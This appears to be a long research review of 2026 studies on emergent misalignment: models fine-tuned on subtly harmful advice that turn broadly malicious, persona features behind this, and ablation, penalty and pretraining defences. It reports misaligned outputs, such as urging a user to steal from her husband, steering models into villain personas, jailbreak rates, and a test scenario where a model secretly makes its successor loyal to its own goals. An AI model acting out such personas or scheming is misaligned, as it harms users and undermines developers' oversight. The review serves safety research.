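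Steering the misaligned models with this one latent brought their misalignment scores below 1%. Fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent, whereas the other latents that realigned the models all increased incoherence. Steering changed no weights, so the misaligned models still had whatever is needed to behave as a helpful assistant, although bad fine-tuning had reduced its activity. A feature from the base model can also steer the ordinary chat model into acting like a villain.

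Raising a persona latent such as #10 causes misalignment, and lowering it reduces misalignment. Raising an assistant latent reduces misalignment in a misaligned model, but lowering it in an aligned model often does little harm. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective features.

A simple model of competition would produce this asymmetry. Suppose that a model gives a malicious answer whenever its villain activity v is greater than its assistant activity a. The ordinary chat model has v = 0 and a = 3. Lowering a to 0 doesn't make it malicious, because v is also 0, but raising v to 4 does. If bad fine-tuning raises v to 2 and lowers a to 1, the model becomes malicious. Either lowering v to 0 or raising a to 3 then corrects it.

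Lowering the assistant persona latent made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", according to the AI model that compared them. This is some evidence against the idea that misalignment is simply what remains once the restraints are gone. If it were, weakening the assistant persona should have been enough to make the answers malicious. The test is not conclusive, because OpenAI lowered one latent at a time, and lowering many together might have a larger effect.

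### The same experiment in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come only from learning to talk about that field. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the copies trained on harmful advice, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

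The team picked 126 latents that looked relevant to misalignment from those that rose most, and steered the well-behaved models with them. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. The table shows the strongest in each model, with the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study. No more than 10% of the steered answers were incoherent.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered | Highest rate after bad fine-tuning |
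|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

As a control, the team steered each model with 50 latents picked at random from those that had risen most. In the three models with reported averages, the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for the random latents, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected ones. So steering alone does not make these models malicious. The averages also show that most of the selected latents had very little effect, so a plausible label is a poor guide to what a latent can do.

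The protective features appeared again. Raising a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%, and raising one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%. But the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it. Lowering the strongest feature in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably realign the models in all three fields, so a persona that can cause misalignment is evidently not always the one responsible for it in a particular model.

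### Tracing the features to web text

Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of pretraining text that could have produced these features. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the team used a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open training corpus, as a substitute. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity.

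The top pages often described villains, many on fan sites about fictional characters. Others dealt with domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The features for sarcasm and jailbreaks responded to pages on all sorts of subjects that had a mocking tone or dealt with getting round restrictions. Text that activates a harmful persona is therefore often harmless in itself, and a filter that removed only dangerous content would leave much of it in.

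The team then fine-tuned models on the pages to see whether such text could cause misalignment. They turned the 1,000 best pages for a feature into questions and answers, cleaning up the format but keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on the raw pages worked even worse, and the models often produced text that looked like a web page instead of an answer.

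The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% with examples inspired by pages for Gemma 3's feature. Examples inspired by random pages produced a rate of only 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same training settings, so the villainous content contributed.

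Wang and colleagues had run into a similar problem with other human writing, including insecure code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths problems. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on this data produced less than 1% misalignment when the answers stayed coherent, and hardly activated the toxic persona latent. Training on versions of some of these datasets that GPT-4o had lightly reworded made the models more coherent but not more misaligned. A language model's wording is therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment.

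Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, instead of teaching the model a new character. Examples of an assistant answering a user's question tyrannically would make this connection more strongly than a story about a tyrant, which would explain why the synthetic examples work better. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of their question-and-answer structure from that of their machine-written style. A fair comparison would need malicious answers to the same questions written by people.

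The search through web pages also cannot show which pages a model learned the feature from. A latent for villains will activate on a page about Sauron whether or not that page or similar ones were important in forming it. To find out, someone would have to add or remove such text during pretraining.

### Whether steering creates the persona

As in other steering experiments, the steering here may have forced the models into states that no real prompt produces. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied common steering vectors in a Qwen model and a Llama model, each on one task. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activations between the two conditions, and they had little effect when scaled to the natural size. A vector can therefore produce the right answer without reproducing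 the state in which the model would normally give it.

Those tasks did not involve personas, but the same gap could exist here. Wang and colleagues express steering strength relative to the size of the activations, so we can't tell from it how steering compares with the latent's natural rise after bad fine-tuning. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that some steered answers break off or stop making sense. The 62% in Gemma 3 is also far above the 35% that bad fine-tuning achieved, so the steered model is unlikely to be in the same state as the fine-tuned one. We should read the 62% as a measure of what the feature can do under strong steering.

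Several other results do not depend on steering a well-behaved model into misbehaving. The toxic persona latent becomes more active after bad fine-tuning without any intervention, and it also responds to villains in ordinary text. Lowering it makes misaligned models behave better, which would be harder to explain if steering had created the persona. Even this test is imperfect, because subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot, as Frank's interventions on censorship did. Removing exactly the persona's contribution would be cleaner, and later work does so with a whole persona subspace.

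In other explanations, personas play no special role. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a proposal by Minegishi and colleagues that training which strengthens one feature also strengthens others with similar directions. Training on bad advice might then strengthen toxic features simply because their directions are similar to those of the features being trained. The fall in loss when the toxic persona is added does not rule this out, because adding one direction also partly activates features with similar directions, including any that are directly useful for predicting bad advice.

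The experiments give good evidence that GPT-4o had a feature for villainous speech before the bad fine-tuning, and that the misaligned models use it. They give much less evidence of a hidden wish to do harm in the ordinary chat model, which almost never gave malicious answers and did not readily do so when OpenAI weakened its assistant latents. Because the comparisons start from a finished chat model, they show what bad fine-tuning does to the persona, but not how active the persona was before alignment tuning or how much that tuning had reduced it.

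## A persona subspace present before harmful fine-tuning

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona by studying models after harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf instead extracted a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice to see whether the training relied on those directions.

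The experiment was meant to decide between two explanations of emergent misalignment. According to the first, the model already represents kinds of authors and uses that representation on every subject. Bad advice on one subject is evidence about the kind of author who would write it, so training on that advice changes the shared representation and affects the model's behaviour on other subjects too. According to the second, the model has no such representation, and training changes it along whatever directions help with the narrow task, some of which happen to affect other behaviour. Only the first explanation predicts that an experimenter could find the relevant directions before fine-tuning and block them to keep the misalignment from spreading.

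### One text, two descriptions of its writer

The model first answered questions about medicine, finance, sport and code under a neutral prompt. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as someone who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after one describing a careful, helpful writer. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations over its words had to come from the prompt.

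Nadaf subtracted one set of activations from the other for 12 questions per domain at 24 layers, and kept the four main directions of the differences. These directions span the domain's persona subspace. On the overlap measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, the subspaces of two domains scored 0.513 on average. This is 657 times the 0.00078 (4/5120) expected for two random four-dimensional subspaces of Qwen's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

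That multiple is less impressive compared with the controls. Nadaf repeated the extraction with prompts describing the writing style, such as formal or casual, and again with prompts describing the topic.

| What the prompts contrasted | Overlap between domains | Multiple of chance | Overlap with the persona core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless or careful writer | 0.513 | 657 | – |
| Writing style | 0.801 | about 1,025 | 0.182 |
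| Topic | 0.455 | about 580 | 0.097 |

Any contrast repeated across four domains apparently produces an overlap hundreds of times above chance, so the last column is more useful. For each contrast, Nadaf merged the four domains' subspaces into a core of eight directions, then measured how much of the persona core lay inside the other two. About 82% of the persona core lay outside the style core and 90% outside the topic core, so the persona directions do not just represent writing style.

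### Blocking the subspace during fine-tuning

To find out whether bad fine-tuning uses these directions, Nadaf trained the model on risky financial advice while removing them from the residual stream h at layers 18, 24 and 30:

h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

Q has at most four columns, each a persona direction at that layer. The operation is ordinary ablation with several directions instead of one. Nadaf applied it on every forward pass during training and switched it off for testing. Another model scored 2,100 answers per condition, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

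| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Reckless answers to finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 27.5% | 89.4% |

Ablating the persona subspace eliminated broad misalignment, and the answers stayed coherent. The result was the same with training data on extreme sports. After a second pass through the financial data, the misalignment rate was 0.02%. The persona directions partly resemble the direction of the assistant's usual character (the assistant direction), with an average cosine of 0.565, so the ablation might have worked by disturbing that character. But when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction, misalignment was again 0.0%.

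However, the model also failed to learn the behaviour it was trained on. Nadaf had required in advance that the rate of reckless financial advice stay within five percentage points of its usual level, but it fell by 90 points. A model that never learned to give reckless advice has nothing to generalise, so the zero in the middle column may mean much less than it seems to.

Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice is part of the broader disposition, in which case blocking one would necessarily block the other. The training may also not have worked. The model was trained with part of its residual stream removed and tested with that part restored, so whatever it learned might work only when that part is missing. Testing it with the subspace still blocked would help show whether this happened. The random control doesn't settle the question, because four random directions carry less than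 0.1% of the stream's squared length on average, and the persona directions carry far more. A fairer control would block directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions.

### Stopping the spread while keeping the narrow lesson

Orgad and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the two behaviours must disappear together. They trained the same Qwen model, among others, on the same three kinds of bad advice (medical, financial and sporting). Before the fine-tuning, they pruned a small set of weights. They found these weights with their usual method, but used examples of bad advice instead of answers to harmful requests.

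Pruning substantially reduced broad misalignment in all three models and all three domains. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, the unpruned Qwen model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. Yet the pruned models learned to give bad advice in the trained domain just as well as the unpruned ones, even on the examples the team had used to choose which weights to prune. Pruning weights chosen from one domain often reduced the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another, but pruning random weights had no such effect.

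When Orgad and colleagues instead pruned the weights that harmful answers depend on, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with a harmful request and volunteering malice to someone who is bored therefore seem to depend on partly different weights, which fits the distinction between ability and disposition. Pruning based on the sports data also noticeably damaged coding in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

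Nadaf also describes a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which blocking a persona direction during training cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% and left the narrow coding skill intact. In another experiment, they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona throughout training, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the direction instead of removing it. They argue that this pushes the activations past zero in the opposite direction, and that the optimiser then overcompensates.

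### BLOCK-EM and the return of misalignment

A gentler approach is to penalise persona features instead of deleting them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and compared its SAE latents at layer 20 before and after. They kept 20 latents that could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model behave better. Then they started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

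total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The penalty for a latent that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened is the square of any rise above its strength in the original model. If its original strength was 2 and it is now 5, the penalty is 9, and if it is now 1, the penalty is zero. For latents that harmful fine-tuning had weakened, the penalty applies to falls below the original strength instead.

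Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers above the penalised one, most of that incoherence disappeared and misalignment fell from 38% to 3%. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from six other kinds of bad training data. At one setting, it cut misalignment by 93% on average, while the models learned the narrow bad behaviour only about 4% less well. Penalising random latents, or those that had changed the most, worked less well or not at all.

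These results came from one pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

The latents might have changed meaning during training, in which case the penalty would no longer have acted on the intended features. The researchers think this is unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but good reconstruction is only indirect evidence that the latents kept their meaning.

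The layers above layer 20 were not producing the misalignment on their own, although the penalty does not reach them and they might have learned to produce misaligned answers from harmless-looking activations. Misalignment also returned when the team froze these layers. In a further test, the team replaced the layer-20 activations for each new token with those of the original model, and the misalignment disappeared.

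The remaining possibility is that the lower layers had learned to use directions at layer 20 that the 20 latents did not cover. The team repeated its search on the relapsed model and found new latents that could steer misalignment. Penalising these along with the old ones kept misalignment lower. The SAE already contained the new latents before any of this training, so the model had probably switched to other features it already had.

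Misalignment stayed near zero through a second pass with Nadaf's complete block. This is weak evidence that a complete block holds up better than a penalty, because two passes are a short test and Nadaf's model had also not learned to give the bad advice. A BLOCK-EM model keeps getting better at giving it, and as long as training rewards that, any unblocked feature that helps is likely to grow.

### Adding the persona to the untouched model

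Nadaf also tried the reverse experiment, adding the leading persona direction to the residual stream of the original chat model, without any fine-tuning, as it answered questions. The direction was added at the same three layers. A dose of 0.3 means that the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
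| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The fall at the last dose occurred only because most of the model's answers had become incoherent. Of the few that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned. A random direction of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose up to 0.30.

At 0.30, the untouched model was more misaligned than the one trained on bad advice. This shows that the chat model could already behave this way before harmful fine-tuning, but the result is poor evidence that it tended to, because the direction came from prompts that described a reckless and harmful writer. Adding the direction is rather like giving the model that description very forcefully, and we would expect a model that can follow instructions to act that way.

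Removing the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned achieved much less than blocking them during training. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. Either a misaligned model has other ways of producing bad answers, or the ablation was too weak. Nadaf cites an experiment by Soligo and colleagues that favours the second explanation. They took a direction from an already misaligned model, and removing it at every layer cut misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at a single layer left 4%. However, their direction may have better matched what fine-tuning had changed, since they found it after fine-tuning and Nadaf found the persona directions before.

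### Why blocking the weights did nothing

In another run, Nadaf left the activations alone and instead stopped training from changing the weights along the persona directions. This had no effect, as the model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Deleting the persona component from the weight changes of three finished fine-tunes didn't help either, and that component made up only 0.3% of the change.

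Part of DPO's effect in GPT-2 came from reducing the activations of toxic neurons without changing what those neurons write to the residual stream. Harmful fine-tuning could similarly increase the activations of neurons that already write along the persona direction.

Restricting a different set of weight directions had some effect. Nadaf blocked a new fine-tune from using eight directions along which all three finished fine-tunes had changed the weights. The new fine-tune's rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The main measure was the margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. The margin fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when Nadaf blocked eight random directions. But a similar margin for requested villain dialogue and other deliberately bad writing fell from 9.3 to 3.5, which would make this a poor defence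 for anyone who wants the model to write fiction.

### Testing whether an edit removes the persona or hides it

To tell whether an edit has removed a pattern or only suppressed it, Nadaf proposes measuring how hard it is to bring the behaviour back by adding the persona direction. If the edit removed the pattern, the edited model should need a larger dose of that direction than the original, or respond less to each increase. If both models respond to the same dose, the edit only suppressed the pattern.

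Nadaf tried this on an edited copy of the original chat model. Each layer has two weight matrices that write into the residual stream. At layers 18, 24 and 30, Nadaf changed both of them so that they could no longer write along the persona directions:

W′ = W − U Uᵀ W

The columns of U are the persona directions from all three layers. Nadaf then added the leading direction at increasing doses and recorded the margin on 75 questions, without generating any answers. Nadaf counted the behaviour as having returned once the margin rose by 4, which multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one by about 55.

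Both models reached that point at a dose of 0.15. Beyond that, the edited model's response was slightly stronger than the original's, with a slope 1.21 times as steep. A random direction barely affected the edited model. Nadaf also extracted the persona again from the edited model to check whether it had moved, and found about 97% of it in the space that the edit should have cleared. No training had taken place, so the persona could not have grown back. The edit had changed 6 of the 96 matrices that write into the stream, and the others could still write along those directions.

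The edit clearly failed this test, but the result could hardly have been different. The edit stopped some weights from writing the persona into the stream but didn't change the weights that read it. Adding the direction by hand replaces what the edited weights would have written, so the rest of the model should respond much as before. The test would be more informative for an edit to the weights that read the persona, or for a retrained model. Even then, passing it would cover only one way of triggering the behaviour. Nadaf also tried a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected. It raised the edited model's margin, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the rise was large enough to count as a return.

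### Insecure code and educational code

Training GPT-4o on unexplained insecure code caused more misalignment than training it on the educational version, as we would expect if the model responds to what the data implies about its author. Nadaf did not see this difference in Qwen's judged answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version, so any difference is in the opposite direction.

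Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction by calculating how the first training step would change the margin. On 69% of questions, a step towards insecure code would raise the margin more than a step towards educational code, but the average difference was only about 7%. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat would raise it more than either. The calculation therefore mostly reflects something common to all three kinds of training, and Nadaf does not know what that is.

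A second prediction was also not supported. If a model infers an author's character, the same amount of bad advice should do more damage when it covers several subjects, because incompetence or malice in four fields is harder to attribute to anything else. Nadaf kept the total amount of text fixed and compared training on one domain with training on four. Training on four domains made 26.9% of answers misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Training on two domains, code and finance, produced 41.0%. The log-probabilities of misaligned answers rose more with four domains than Nadaf's merged single-domain models predicted, but the full margin moved in the opposite direction.

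After these results, the blocking experiment is the main evidence left for the first explanation. It supports the view that harmful fine-tuning depends on the persona directions in this model, but it provides little evidence that the model reaches them by inferring what sort of person wrote the data.

### Three fine-tunes and the same attention heads

If different kinds of bad advice lead to the same persona, they might also act through the same parts of the network. Nadaf found that the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes shift Qwen's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components responsible in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

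The researchers searched among attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction from pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this shifted the activations in that direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the five with the largest shifts in all three fine-tunes. If the rankings were random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001.

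To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while the tuned model wrote its answers. The table compares this with replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
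| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The effect was large for five heads, although the medical model kept more than half of its misalignment. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Giving one fine-tune these heads' outputs from another restored on average between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for bad answers.

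The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and all three models started from the same chat model and the same random seed. Replacing a head's output also undoes any earlier changes that reach it, so these heads may only pass along a signal that fine-tuning created elsewhere. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this limit and do not claim to have found the complete circuit. Their result is consistent with a persona that existed before the fine-tuning, but three similar fine-tunes of one model might also change the same heads for other reasons, for example because those heads influence the tone of any advice.

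### How far back the persona goes

Nadaf's results all come from one model, and not all models show emergent misalignment. Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning can predict its behaviour afterwards. They recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on each test question, then fine-tuned the chat versions on narrow bad data. Activations from either the base or the chat model predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. This is limited evidence for a persona, because activations also encode what a question is about, and some subjects leave more room for a harmful answer than others.

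Zhang and colleagues also compared the misaligned models directly with the base model. The misaligned models kept some of the base model's pattern but had not simply reverted to it. On the larger sets of questions, their harmlessness scores correlated with the base model's at only about 0.3, and most of them had typical scores significantly different from the base model's. If bad fine-tuning only stripped away the safety training, the misaligned models and the base model should behave much alike.

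"Pre-existing" in Nadaf's title means present before the harmful fine-tuning. The model had already been through pretraining and alignment tuning, and either could have produced the persona directions. Alignment tuning is a plausible source because the persona directions resemble the assistant direction, and a model that has learned to be a careful adviser may also have learned what a reckless one is like. Pretraining is also plausible, because Nadaf describes work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted persona directions very early in another model's pretraining and used them to steer the finished chat model. Those early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so later training evidently changed them considerably. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on Qwen's base model the most valuable remaining experiment.

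## Changing the pretraining text and tuning afterwards

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of alignment tuning by pretraining versions of a model on different text, giving every version the same post-training, and checking which differences remain.

### Pretraining on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to train. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a last stage of pretraining on longer and better documents, added 50 billion.

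The four main models differed mostly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text after a keyword filter had removed about 9% of it, including most documents about AI and many others. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI misbehaves in one model's documents and behaves well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens and imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres.

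The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompts that vary the wording and the order of the options. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect generalises.

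Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% on the covered scenarios and from 40% to 6% on the others. Documents about misbehaving AI raised it only to 51% on the covered scenarios and made no difference on the others. Filtering lowered the rate to 31% on the covered scenarios and 22% on the others.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned to predict bad behaviour from AI. It may have had no strong preference. Another model was trained on text about misbehaving AI only in an extra billion tokens at the very end of pretraining. It chose the misaligned option 74% of the time, which is less likely to be due to chance.

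### The same tuning for every model

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. They prompted the tuned models as either an AI assistant or a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant. The table shows misalignment rates on the covered scenarios.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before tuning | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
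|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most of it filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving AI, last 1% only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
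| Well-behaved AI, last 1% only | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Tuning brought the models closer together but left large differences. With the "AI assistant" prompt, which is closest to the one used before tuning, tuning lowered the ordinary model's rate by less than four points. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. However, the safety examples used in tuning mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios are about deception and power-seeking. Tuning aimed at those behaviours might have left smaller differences. The mismatch may also explain why the models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI became slightly worse after tuning.

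The third row shows the strangest result. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main models before tuning, but better than the ordinary one afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in tuning. But the models trained on such documents only late in pretraining stayed worse than the ordinary model. They were also trained on about a tenth as many of them, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference. It could also be due to chance, because the team trained each version only once.

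### Further training on harmless data

Tice and colleagues trained their tuned models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. They were testing for alignment elasticity, a tendency Ji and colleagues had reported for tuned models to drift back towards their pretraining level of misalignment during unrelated training. Such drift would be expected if tuning changed the base model only superficially.

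This result is evidence that pretraining has lasting effects, because the differences between the models persisted through a further round of training. The effects of tuning persisted too. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining did not go back up towards 51%, which is evidence against the thin-layer picture.

The test was fairly mild, though. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training, so more training on them may have changed little. The data also didn't reward misaligned choices, whereas Jain and colleagues revived lost abilities through training that required them. The test could therefore miss a suppressed pattern if the new training didn't disturb whatever suppressed it.

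In a harsher test, the team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All four showed emergent misalignment, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistent protection. One of the four had been trained on little text about AI, so stories about evil machines are probably not the only source of this behaviour. The filter would have left many human villains in the text, and Vetter and colleagues found that persona features also respond to them.

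These experiments measured only the models' answers. Training on text about well-behaved AI might have weakened a villainous persona, strengthened a helpful one, or taught the model which kind of option an AI usually picks. Tice and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers could use a crosscoder to compare the models' features.

### Models that never read the text

Models pretrained without text on dangerous biology are the best available comparison for knowledge that is really absent. They resisted far more retraining than models with safeguards added later. O'Brien and colleagues also trained these models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge afterwards, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Harmless training can therefore weaken some kinds of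 tuning, which makes the stability of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* more informative.

Slow relearning still doesn't reliably show that a model lacks the information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, report that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse when they rewrote the models' weights without changing their outputs.

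A model can also be slower to learn something than one that never saw it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and, in some models, also trained against medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the models with this added training needed over 20 times as much medical text as those with filtering alone to predict it as well as an unfiltered model. If training can add such resistance, a tuned model might relearn a harmful pattern as slowly as a filtered model while still containing traces of the pattern. Recovery tests are therefore more convincing alongside evidence from inside the model.

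### Toxic text as an aid to control

Filtering has worked less well for toxicity than for facts, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues for leaving some toxic text in the pretraining data. It builds on Lee and colleagues' finding that tuning bypasses toxic mechanisms without deleting them. If toxicity will stay in the model anyway, it may be better to give it a clear representation that later training can target.

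The argument depends on how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with other directions. For a feature i whose direction vᵢ has length one,

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all other features j

If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with a direction the model uses for medical vocabulary, subtracting 5 units of toxicity also removes 4 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.1, it removes only half a unit. In a toy transformer that had to store 12 features in a residual stream of four numbers, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and they became less entangled as their share of the training data grew.

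The main experiment used OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. All were trained on the same amount of clean web text, with 4chan text added in proportions from 0% to 25%. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, for which steering worked best. The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective API, which rated continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. Steering shifted the activations of the 30 attention heads where a probe could best detect toxicity.

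| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The DPO row is the most relevant to alignment tuning. The same DPO tuning lowered toxicity by about 3 points in the clean model and by 22 in the model whose pretraining text included 4chan. The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before DPO and less toxic after it.

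Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so the steering results are less impressive than they look. The 4chan model's prediction loss on ordinary text rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Medium steering allows a fairer comparison because it gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's. The 4chan model's toxicity was then 8.2, still well below the clean model's 19.8. But this advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, where the same comparison gave 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one.

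Lower entanglement is a plausible explanation for these results, but the evidence for it in the OLMo models is indirect. When 25% of the pretraining text came from 4chan, the accuracy of probes on single attention heads rose by only about one percentage point on average, although it rose more for a few heads. Without steering, an optimised jailbreak succeeded on 82% of requests in the 4chan model and 80% in the clean one, so toxic pretraining text alone did not protect the model. With strong steering, these rates fell to 38.5% and 46% respectively.

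### Values that fade and values that last

Developers can also add documents between pretraining and post-training, which is much cheaper than training a new model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used this method to teach compassion for animals, a value that ordinary alignment tuning mostly leaves out. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented animal welfare as part of good decision-making, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. An AI judge then scored both copies' answers to 26 questions involving animals.

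| Unrelated instruction examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

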